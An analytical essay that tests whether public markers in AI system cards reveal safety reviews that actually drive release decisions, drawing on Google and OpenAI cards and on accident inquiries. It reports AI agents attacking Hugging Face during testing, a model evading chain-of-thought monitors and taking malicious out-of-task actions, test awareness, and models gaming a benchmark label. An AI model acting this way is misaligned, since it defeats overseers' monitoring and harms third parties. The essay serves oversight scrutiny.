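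Google seems to have copied one conclusion about everyday safety from the Gemini 3 Pro model card into the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, changing only the names. In November, it wrote that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed its predecessor "across both safety and tone", and the largest safety change was a 10.4% improvement. In February, it made the same claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no score had changed by more than 0.33%. Two of the three safety scores seem to have got slightly worse, since Google labelled the changes "non-egregious", a word it uses for losses. A few lines later, it described the results as consistent with the old model's, which is a fairer summary.

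A footnote to the February table also contains a small carried-over error. It explains the tone score as a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was correct in the November card, but the February table compares the new model with Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that nobody proofread the note carefully, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the tests, whose results are new.

A text-overlap score would understate how much this card carries over, because ten of its entries are mainly links to the old one. If Google had pasted in the old paragraphs instead, the score would have been higher, but the card would have carried over the same information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, which covers another model based on Gemini 3 Pro, uses the same links for the model's architecture and training data.

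### Gemini 3 Deep Think: a finding borrowed for a week

On 12 February 2026, a week before it published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computation to solve hard problems. Google offered the upgrade to subscribers on its Ultra plan, according to its launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes the benchmark methods, but Google did not publish safety results at launch.

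Google first defended the release by citing its evaluations of the older model. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson justified this by saying that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had done additional evaluations. Zvi's newsletter post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google corrected its first statement but maintained that its safety framework had not required a new assessment.

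The first answer seems to have been about the wrong model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* explains that the new Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced. Gallagher infers the same from the timing. For seven days, people were apparently using a new model while Google cited the old model's safety results.

Before this was known, Noam Brown of OpenAI had offered a partial defence, similar to the one commenters made for GPT-5.4 Pro. He argued that if companies tested what a model can do with a large computing budget, a mode like Deep Think would probably add little risk beyond making that performance easier to get.

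That argument is reasonable for a mode that only runs an old model for longer, but the benchmark scores suggest that most of the improvement came from the new model. On ARC-AGI-2, the new Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77.1% accounts for 46 of those points.

Google's rules do allow it to inherit findings. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a new risk assessment when a later version is materially more capable, but lets the company skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". The Gemini 3.1 Pro card explains the reasoning behind this, which Google calls a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the danger threshold. In symbols, the assumption is:

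Alert threshold + largest gain before the next test < danger threshold

With an alert threshold of 70 and a danger threshold of 100, the buffer works as long as models gain less than 30 points between tests. A model that scored 69 and then gained 40 points would pass both thresholds before anyone tested it again.

The buffer could not justify reusing the cybersecurity finding, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google evidently recognised this, since it did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google found that the model was still below the danger threshold, and that Deep Think did considerably worse on cyber tasks than the ordinary mode after accounting for computing costs.

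Those results support Google's claim that the release was safe, and since they appeared a week later, the company had plausibly done some of the tests before launch. Outsiders don't know which tests it had finished by 12 February. If Google had the results, it could have cited them in its first answer instead of another model's evaluation.

Google had handled an earlier upgrade better. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the model card for the August 2025 version reported a safety review under the framework. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has no entry between Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Google revised its framework in April 2026, and a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new text clearer about when and how the company reassesses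 new versions.

### In defence of repeating yourself

Stable wording helps readers notice real changes, which a complete rewrite could hide. In November, Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February, it described the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro as "highly accurate and actionable". Both model cards say that the model did not give sufficiently complete instructions, and the rest of the sentence is similar enough that a careful reader can see the newer model was more useful to an attacker.

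Renaming a test can also make it look new. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, but said the underlying test was the same. It also said it had merged its tests for hate and harassment. Without those notes, someone comparing the card with an earlier one might have thought OpenAI had dropped two tests and added one.

This defence works only if the methods have changed as little as the text. Both Google cards contain the same warning that the company has improved its automated safety tests, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google therefore reports each model's change from its predecessor. But a reader can't reliably add those changes together to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the tests may have changed in between.

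Penalising developers for repeated text would also be a mistake because they could use a language model to reword an old card in minutes. This could lower their overlap score without any new tests, and it could introduce errors. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) evaluated 48 generated cards and found invented information in about 10% of their sections, including, in 15 cards, the section on who the model was for.

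Developers could label each safety finding as new, rerun or inherited. For an inherited finding, they would name the model and version tested, describe what has changed since, and explain why the result still applies. OpenAI's addendum already does part of this. A developer could falsely label an old result as new, but test logs could disprove that claim, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk could have legal consequences under SB 53.

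## Do the markers match what investigations later found inside organisations?

Checking a marker requires evidence from inside the review as well as the public record. Organisations rarely open their files except after a disaster or a lawsuit. The best evidence comes from older fields, where official inquiries obtained test results, minutes and emails.

### Four accidents and 16 reassuring activities

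Rae and Alexander worked from the official reports on four accidents:

- **Columbia, 2003.** Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.
- **Deepwater Horizon, 2010.** An oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the rig's crew was preparing to seal it, and 11 people died.
- **Boeing 787, 2013.** Lithium-ion batteries failed in two new airliners within nine days. One caught fire on the ground in Boston and the other forced an emergency landing.
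- **Australia's home insulation programme, 2009–10.** Four young installers died on projects subsidised by the government.

For each accident, the researchers listed the safety activities in the files and checked whether any of four explanations accounted for each activity's failure, such as that it was irrelevant to the accident. If none did, they classed the activity as "probatively blind", meaning that it gave people more confidence than its findings warranted. They describe 16 such activities.

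In all four cases, people expected a reassuring answer before they started. NASA had flown 111 successful shuttle missions. On the day of the blowout, a ceremony on the rig marked seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The 787's battery maker had more than 14,000 similar cells in service and had never seen one overheat uncontrollably. The expectation was weakest in Australia, where officials had no particular faith in the insulation but assumed state safety inspectors would deal with any danger.

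This matters because an alarming test result could mean that either the system or the test is faulty, and people who already trust the system tend to blame the test.

### Columbia: a strict rule that wore away

The shuttle's original design rules allowed no debris to come off the fuel tank. Foam came off anyway, including the left bipod ramp on at least four flights before Columbia's last. NASA at first classed the foam loss as an anomaly, which required proof that it did not threaten the flight. It later classed one case as an "accepted risk". By the flight before Columbia's last, the tank was listed in the briefing slides as "safe to fly with no new concerns".

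A report that accompanied the slides put the chance of losing no foam from that area at 99%. The four known losses in about 110 flights gave a loss rate of nearly 4%, and others could have been missed because nobody had been able to see the ramp on many flights. Investigators later estimated the loss rate at 10%.

The review for Columbia's last flight relied partly on the review for the previous flight. That review relied on an older hazard report, which seems to have been a single line in a log. During the last flight, engineers used a modelling tool to estimate the damage from the foam. It predicted dangerous damage, but they considered the tool too cautious and judged the damage acceptable. They were not very confident in this judgment and asked for photographs of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. Their doubts became less prominent as the result moved up to the managers.

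Anyone with access to the paperwork could have seen that the threshold had moved and old findings had accumulated. The public saw a much more reassuring sign when NASA grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002 to repair cracked fuel-line liners, which delayed Columbia's last flight. Reviews did drive NASA's decision about the cracks, and an outsider would reasonably have taken the grounding as strong evidence that they drove its decisions in general. But NASA allowed launches to continue despite another danger.

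Rae and Alexander acknowledge some doubt about this case, because the official investigators' language sometimes suggests that managers knew about the risk and accepted it. If so, the failure was in how managers responded to the risk. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence that managers had knowingly accepted it.

### Deepwater Horizon: choosing which reading counts

Before sealing the well, the crew had to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding. They would lower the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and watch it. If the cement was sound, nothing would flow and the pressure would stay at zero.

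The pressure rose in each of the first three tests. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe must be squeezing it, an effect nobody had described before. They then ran the test on a smaller pipe, saw no rise there and accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The criterion existed before the test, but the crew chose which reading to apply it to.

The cement had been tested four times in the laboratory. The first three tests found it unstable, and staff blamed the way the tests had been done. The fourth finished after the cement was in the well, too late to affect the decision to use it.

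An outsider could not have seen any of these results, but BP's spill response plan was on file with a federal regulator and shared much of its text with the plans of four competitors. A reader who noticed the copying would have been right to worry about BP's safety work, but partly by luck, because a copied spill plan is not evidence about a cement test.

The same reader might have been reassured by the blowout preventer, the device meant to cut the pipe and close the well in an emergency. Its control system alone had a 472-page risk assessment. But the device failed because the pipe had buckled, which the assessment did not consider. The assessment's length and technical detail did not show whether it had covered the right danger.

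### Boeing 787: four organisations and one nail

In November 2006 the battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. The test used a development version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature, in a set-up that did not fully match the aircraft.

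Thales, which designed the battery system, built its risk calculations on GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing used Thales's analysis in its own, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's. Rae and Alexander call this chain an "inverted pyramid". Each approval made the work look better supported, but none of these organisations repeated the test.

According to Rae and Alexander, the final assessment estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. Even if the true rate had been a thousand times higher than estimated, the chance of two or more failures that early would have been about 1 in 74,000.

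GS Yuasa's long trouble-free record could not support such a small number either. By the rule of three, 14,000 cells without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 4,700 cells over the time they had been in use.

The markers failed most clearly in this case. The analysis came before certification, so its timing looked right. The FAA had also published nine special conditions for the batteries in advance, which in essence required any failure to be either harmless or extremely remote. These strict thresholds stayed in place, but the FAA was much less demanding about the evidence it accepted to show that Boeing had met them.

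GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. That low rate could have reflected good manufacturing or weak inspection. Investigators later found that the scanners' settings were too coarse to show the defects the scans were meant to find.

### Home insulation: a start date before a risk assessment

The public had a useful warning about the Australian programme's timing. The government announced the programme on 3 February 2009 as part of its response to the financial crisis, with a start date of 1 July. Officials held their first risk workshop a month after the announcement. The later inquiry found that they had treated the start date as non-negotiable from the beginning.

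Industry representatives told officials in February about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, which can electrocute an installer who staples it through a cable. The officials did not ask for more information. They finished their risk register in April, after several workshops and with help from outside consultants, but it no longer included the concerns about training and workplace safety that people had raised earlier. The exercise left the programme's managers less aware of the danger than before.

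That month the government also changed how the programme would work. Officials had planned to use a few large contractors, who would train their own staff, but now householders could hire small firms themselves. Nobody seems to have updated the register, so a finding about the original plan carried over to a rather different programme.

One installer told the inquiry that the chairman of an industry meeting had discouraged him from discussing safety, and that he had gathered he should not "rock the boat". The minutes, the only contemporary record, do not match his recollection and record no disagreement. After the first death, in October, officials briefed the minister three times in four days. The briefings described the risk of electrocution but advised against removing foil from the programme.

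### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft everyone trusted

The loss of a British Nimrod is the closest of these cases to a system card, because it involved a document written to show that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry that reported in 2009. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the crew could not reach the fire and that no automatic system covered that part of the aircraft.

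The Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe to fly, was only 18 months old. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people who produced it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

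Several markers would have raised doubts for anyone who could read the Nimrod safety case. The Air Force had been flying the aircraft for decades, so the safety case came long after the decision it was supposed to justify. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the people who prepared it mostly gathered existing documents and did little new analysis. Haddon-Cave found this so common in military safety cases that he called it "archaeology". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes it in a list of faults.

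The most obvious sign was in the hazard list, and a reader needed no engineering knowledge to see it. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified".

The record also contained a frank internal warning from 1998, when a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness wrote of a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and increasing demands. The warning might have reassured a reader that people could speak up, but Haddon-Cave concluded that managers did not pay enough attention to it in the years that followed. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* reproduces the part of the inquiry that covers the warning.

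His remedies included renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers. Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion but agreed with the reason for it. The Nimrod example is relevant to OpenAI's proposal that developers write safety cases for their training runs, because the format did not prevent the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case from starting with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

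### Scoring the markers

The table shows what each marker would have suggested to someone with access to all the paperwork. "Doubt" is the right answer in every column, because each inquiry found that the safety work had failed. Another reader might judge several entries differently.

| Marker | Columbia | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing 787 | Home insulation | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reassurance | Doubt | Reassurance | Doubt | Doubt |
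| Thresholds | Doubt | Doubt | Reassurance | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recorded dissent | Doubt | Unclear | Unclear | Doubt | Reassurance |
| Response to adverse findings | Reassurance | Doubt | Unclear | Doubt | Unclear |
| Carried-over material | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt |

Of the markers, carried-over material best matched what investigations later found, but mainly when it consisted of old findings. In the Columbia and 787 cases, reviewers repeatedly treated the previous review's conclusion as established, and this mattered much more than how the documents were worded.

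Before the accidents, the public could plausibly have seen only four of these signs: the grounding of the shuttle fleet, the FAA's conditions, the start date of the insulation programme and the text of BP's spill plan. The first two were reassuring, so half of them were misleading.

### Why disasters make a poor test

All five cases ended badly, so they don't show how often a marker appears in organisations whose reviews work. A reader needs that rate too to calculate the marker's likelihood ratio. Suppose carried-over findings appear before every disaster but also in 80% of organisations with sound reviews. Seeing one would then raise the probability of a review that only builds a record from 50% to only 56%.

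The true figure could well be that high. Rae and Alexander believe that the conditions behind these failures exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with dangerous systems. They list seven of these conditions, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a focus on compliance, and too little time or money to fix what the review finds.

They also chose accidents whose published accounts already emphasised beliefs about safety, and they accepted those accounts' claims about causes. It is therefore unsurprising that they found mistaken beliefs to be important in all four.

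Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed the shuttle can pull every document about foam out of the archive. Managers at the time saw those documents among papers on many other hazards, most of which never hurt anyone. The archive of a successful programme might contain similar warnings, borrowed conclusions and confidently worded slides.

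An accident also doesn't prove that a review only built a record, because a review can influence every decision and still miss the fatal hazard. An organisation whose review influences nothing can avoid an accident by luck. The five inquiries are useful because they examined how people handled the evidence, which the deaths alone would not have shown.

### Inside accounts of AI releases

No AI release has gone through an inquiry like these. The evidence comes from press reports, court testimony and statements by people who have left AI developers, and nearly all of it is about OpenAI.

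The most detailed early account of a launch is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. It published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

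The timing marker was therefore consistent with the newspaper's report, and outsiders could see it two months earlier. But the report shows only that the tests were rushed. OpenAI judged the model safe enough to release, so nobody knows what it would have done after a bad result. When OpenAI updated the same model in April 2025, it overrode its testers' doubts about the model's behaviour, and nothing public at the time revealed the disagreement.

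*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that emerged in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She did not believe he was telling the truth.

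If her account is right, the five markers would be unlikely to reveal the weakness it describes, because they all depend on a review having taken place. A company can publish a careful report of its tests on launch day without mentioning that it skipped a committee's review of the model.

A former board member, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT in November 2022, but few developers published them then, so outsiders could have learned little from its absence. Both witnesses have interests that may affect their testimony. Murati now runs a rival company, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) reports that in 2023 she wanted Altman to remain chief executive.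 Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

### People who left

David Robinson may know more than any other public critic about how OpenAI's system cards relate to its decisions. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it sprints between launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

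Robinson, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, traced the problem to a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This optimism is close to the expectation of safety that preceded the four accidents, except that OpenAI expects to find problems and relies on fixing them after release.

OpenAI looked better on the markers than in Robinson's account. It had published the cards for o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on launch day. Within days of his resignation, news also broke that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, which is strong evidence that its safety review influenced decisions. These facts are compatible with his criticism, because a company may stop a model that fails its tests and still spend too little time on testing. Robinson's published remarks are about care in general and do not establish whether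 any of his 12 reports changed a release.

Earlier departures followed a similar pattern. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's long-term safety team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a forum post that quotes Leike, adds that the long-term safety team reportedly never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Such a shortfall could weaken every review the team worked on without appearing in any system card.

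According to the same post, OpenAI's agreements barring former staff from criticising the company date back to at least 2019. Some former staff may therefore have stayed silent in earlier years because of these agreements.

A dismissal can be harder to interpret than a resignation. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". If OpenAI fired her for her objection, that would be evidence that it punished dissent, but the public facts don't establish whether it did.

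Other companies have produced less inside evidence, though Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's threshold judgements is one example.

### Had anyone flagged the risk before Hugging Face?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. These details come from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on the emails and on unnamed employees.

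That exchange is unusually direct evidence that a release date limited what a safety concern could change, much as the July start date did in Australia. The exchange became public only in September, after the attack.

The investigation describes private warnings but does not establish whether any published review had raised the same concern. OpenAI's rules gave its reviewers little reason to raise it, because the rules required safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical for cybersecurity. A danger that arose during testing could therefore fall outside the review that led to the system card.

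The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex came fairly close to being a warning of the attack. Outsiders who followed it would have known five months beforehand that OpenAI was reading its rules on misbehaving models narrowly. But the dispute concerned a released product, while the attack came from models under test, so it gave outsiders a reason for general concern rather than a basis for predicting the attack.

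Anthropic's review more clearly failed to give warning of the company's incidents that summer, as the company acknowledged. A reader could not have told from the dates, thresholds or wording of its reports what the audits had missed.

The inside accounts cover three OpenAI releases with known dates: ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the 2025 update to GPT-4o. Only the GPT-4o launch came with a clear public warning from one of the markers. This sample cannot show how reliable the markers are, because it is small, comes from one company and was chosen because somebody complained. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could add better evidence if it goes far enough for the state to obtain OpenAI's internal messages about what its reviewers found and who read their findings.

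## What do the markers say when all five are applied to one release?

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of the markers because they give conflicting results for it. OpenAI published the system card on launch day, rated the model at the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity and restricted the model's strongest abilities. Eleven days later, a watchdog accused OpenAI of leaving out risk ratings that its own legally binding framework describes.

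### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that expert assessments and tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

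A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI gave specific reasons for that rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

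The rollout began on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. On the same day, it published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a shorter *Safety overview* (2026), whose text is also the first section of the card.

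### The missing risk tiers

The complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, is about OpenAI's other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out three risk tiers for most of the dangers it covers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

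The complaint centres on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess this risk, so the ratings OpenAI published do not cover it.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI (2026) had already given the two policies these roles when it announced the governance framework on 28 May, so it did not invent this answer in response to the complaint. But OpenAI says in the governance framework that the document is its official framework under California's Act. In its reply, OpenAI explained which policy guides its decisions, but not whether it complied with the policy that the state can enforce.

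OpenAI has a defence in the framework's wording. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It may have assigned tiers and kept them private, or judged the loss-of-control tiers impracticable, since it calls most of them "exploratory".

Readers can infer two of the ratings. Tier 3 for cyber offence is defined the same way as the Critical threshold, so Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI also rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, a rating that closely matches the framework's Tier 2.

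Readers would have learned something new from the loss-of-control rating. A model reaches Tier 2 if it is broadly as good as a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to. It released the model anyway, because Astra had been more likely to respect restrictions in alignment tests. Readers can't tell whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably" for Tier 2, or whether anyone at OpenAI considered the question.

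The card's change log lists six updates by 29 September, and none of them adds risk tiers. California's lawsuit of 16 November also raises loss of control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Its account of the lawsuit does not mention the tiers.

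### Scoring the release

In this table, a marker is met if the public evidence suggests that the review drives decisions. The last column gives an innocent explanation for each unmet marker and a less flattering explanation for each met one.

| Marker | Score | Main evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Met | System card published on launch day | The law requires it |
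| Thresholds | Met for cyber; risk tiers not visible | OpenAI applied a definition it had published before the tests | OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately |
| Recorded dissent | Not visible | No known public account of the Safety Advisory Group's discussion | The group may have agreed |
| Response to adverse findings | Met | Paused work, slower release, restricted access | The Hugging Face attack may have forced some of the changes |
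| Carried-over material | Met | New scores, and several new tests | New tests can still miss the danger |

The timing score does not reflect some unfinished work. On 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, although its latest round of attempts to break them was still under way. Apollo Research had three days to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra while it carries out tasks.

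The thresholds for biology were less settled than the one for cyber. OpenAI was retiring two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and adding three new ones. It called the new thresholds "preliminary" and based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says it began working on replacements before it tested Astra, but it doesn't say when it set the thresholds.

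The switch does not seem to have changed the outcome, because Astra scored below the threshold on both the old and new tests. On the test that OpenAI kept, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. One of the retired tests was also flawed, because some earlier versions of the model had used a label in the test software containing "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect.

OpenAI's rule on monitoring is much vaguer. The company says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not define the limit, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the next model has exceeded it.

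The card shows no internal dissent, but it includes doubts from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo found little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised it was being tested and the testing period was short.

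Those caveats are useful, but they concern the evidence, not the decision to release. The Safety Advisory Group may simply have agreed about the release, although NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on that allegation.

OpenAI's response to adverse findings is the strongest evidence in its favour. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Preparedness Framework also required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, so outsiders can hold OpenAI to that rule next time. They can't do the same with Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, because that was voluntary.

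Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the delay, though, because the company missed no announced launch date. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame even on 1 September. The warning came 27 days before the launch, but some of that time may already have been in the schedule.

OpenAI also responded very differently to its two main adverse findings. The cyber result crossed a threshold and led to restrictions, but the launch went ahead despite a drop in monitorability, which crossed no published threshold. That drop may still have influenced the safeguards, since OpenAI extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with software tools, which took significant computing power.

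The results of two alignment tests cannot have been carried over from an earlier card, because OpenAI built those tests after Astra had finished training. OpenAI has since added an appendix to the card on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and another a week later on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The marker for carried-over material also applies to each appendix, since a finding about Astra may not hold for a different model or an always-on agent.

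### When silence counts as failure

Astra's score can range from 100% to 60% on the same facts, depending on how a reader treats missing information. A reader who ignores whatever is not visible would give it four out of four. Counting the missing dissent as a failure makes the score four out of five, and also failing the threshold marker because of the missing tiers makes it three out of five.

Likelihood ratios show the same problem more clearly. The next table starts from a 50% chance that the review drives decisions. It reuses invented ratios from earlier examples for the on-time card, the changed release and the lack of dissent, and adds new guesses for the rest.

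| Evidence | Silence as weak evidence | Missing dissent as failure | Missing dissent and tiers as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card published on time | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Cyber threshold fixed in advance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New findings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Release changed after a bad result | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No visible dissent | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No published tiers | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All ratios multiplied | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
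| Probability of a decision-driving review | 84% | 58% | 26% |

The reader's conclusion reverses between the first column and the last. But a ratio of 0.25 for missing dissent would be right only if reviews that drive decisions left dissent out of the public record a quarter as often as reviews that only build a record. Few developers publish any dissent, so 0.93 is much more plausible.

The right ratio for the missing tiers is harder to guess. A company that cared only about its record would have had good reason to fill them in, because writing "Tier 3" in a system card takes no engineering work. The omission would then suggest carelessness about the governance framework rather than a weak review. But a company might also leave out a loss-of-control rating because publishing it could be awkward in court.

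A simple total also gives every marker the same weight. With these numbers, the changed release alone would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 75%, while the on-time card would raise it to just over 50%, yet each earns one point. Two of the points also overlap, because the Critical threshold required the stronger safeguards. If the threshold adds no evidence once the reader knows about the changed release, the 84% in the first column falls to 77%.

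Above all, a total such as "four out of five" would hide the difference between the two adverse findings. OpenAI restricted Astra over a danger its rules covered, but released it despite a problem for which those rules set no clear limit.

### What each marker costs to fake

Suppose a developer has fixed its launch date and terms, will not change them whatever its review finds, and wants to satisfy as many markers as possible. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

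1. **Timing.** Staff publish the card on the morning of the launch. This costs almost nothing, and covered developers have to do it anyway.
2. **Carried-over material.** Staff run the usual tests on the new model and print the new scores. They need some computing power and perhaps a few days, but nobody has to act on the results.
3. **Recorded dissent.** The company publishes a minor objection with a polite reply. Writing it is cheap, but a lawyer might later quote it in court.
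4. **Thresholds.** The company sets them too high for its next model to reach. This is free at first, but models improve, and eventually the company has to act, break its rule in public or rewrite it.
5. **Response to adverse findings.** The company can blame safety for a delay that it needed anyway. If it has no such delay, it has to give up revenue, and by then it has changed the release.

This order is a judgement, and a company that is already being sued might find the dissent marker harder to satisfy than the thresholds marker. It is much clearer that the last marker is harder to satisfy than the other four, which a company can meet with paperwork and routine testing, at least until a model reaches one of the company's thresholds.

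If a regulator or a large customer published a checklist with one point per marker, a developer could score 80% without letting any finding affect a launch. This could happen even if its managers weren't cynical, because a compliance team with a limited budget would naturally start with the easiest points and might never get to the last one.

The complaint about risk tiers shows how this could happen. OpenAI could answer much of it by adding a three-row table to Astra's system card, with Tier 3 for cyber, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, and some rating for loss of control. The record would be more complete, but Astra's safeguards and launch date would be the same. The table would still be somewhat useful, because outsiders could challenge the loss-of-control rating if it looked too low.

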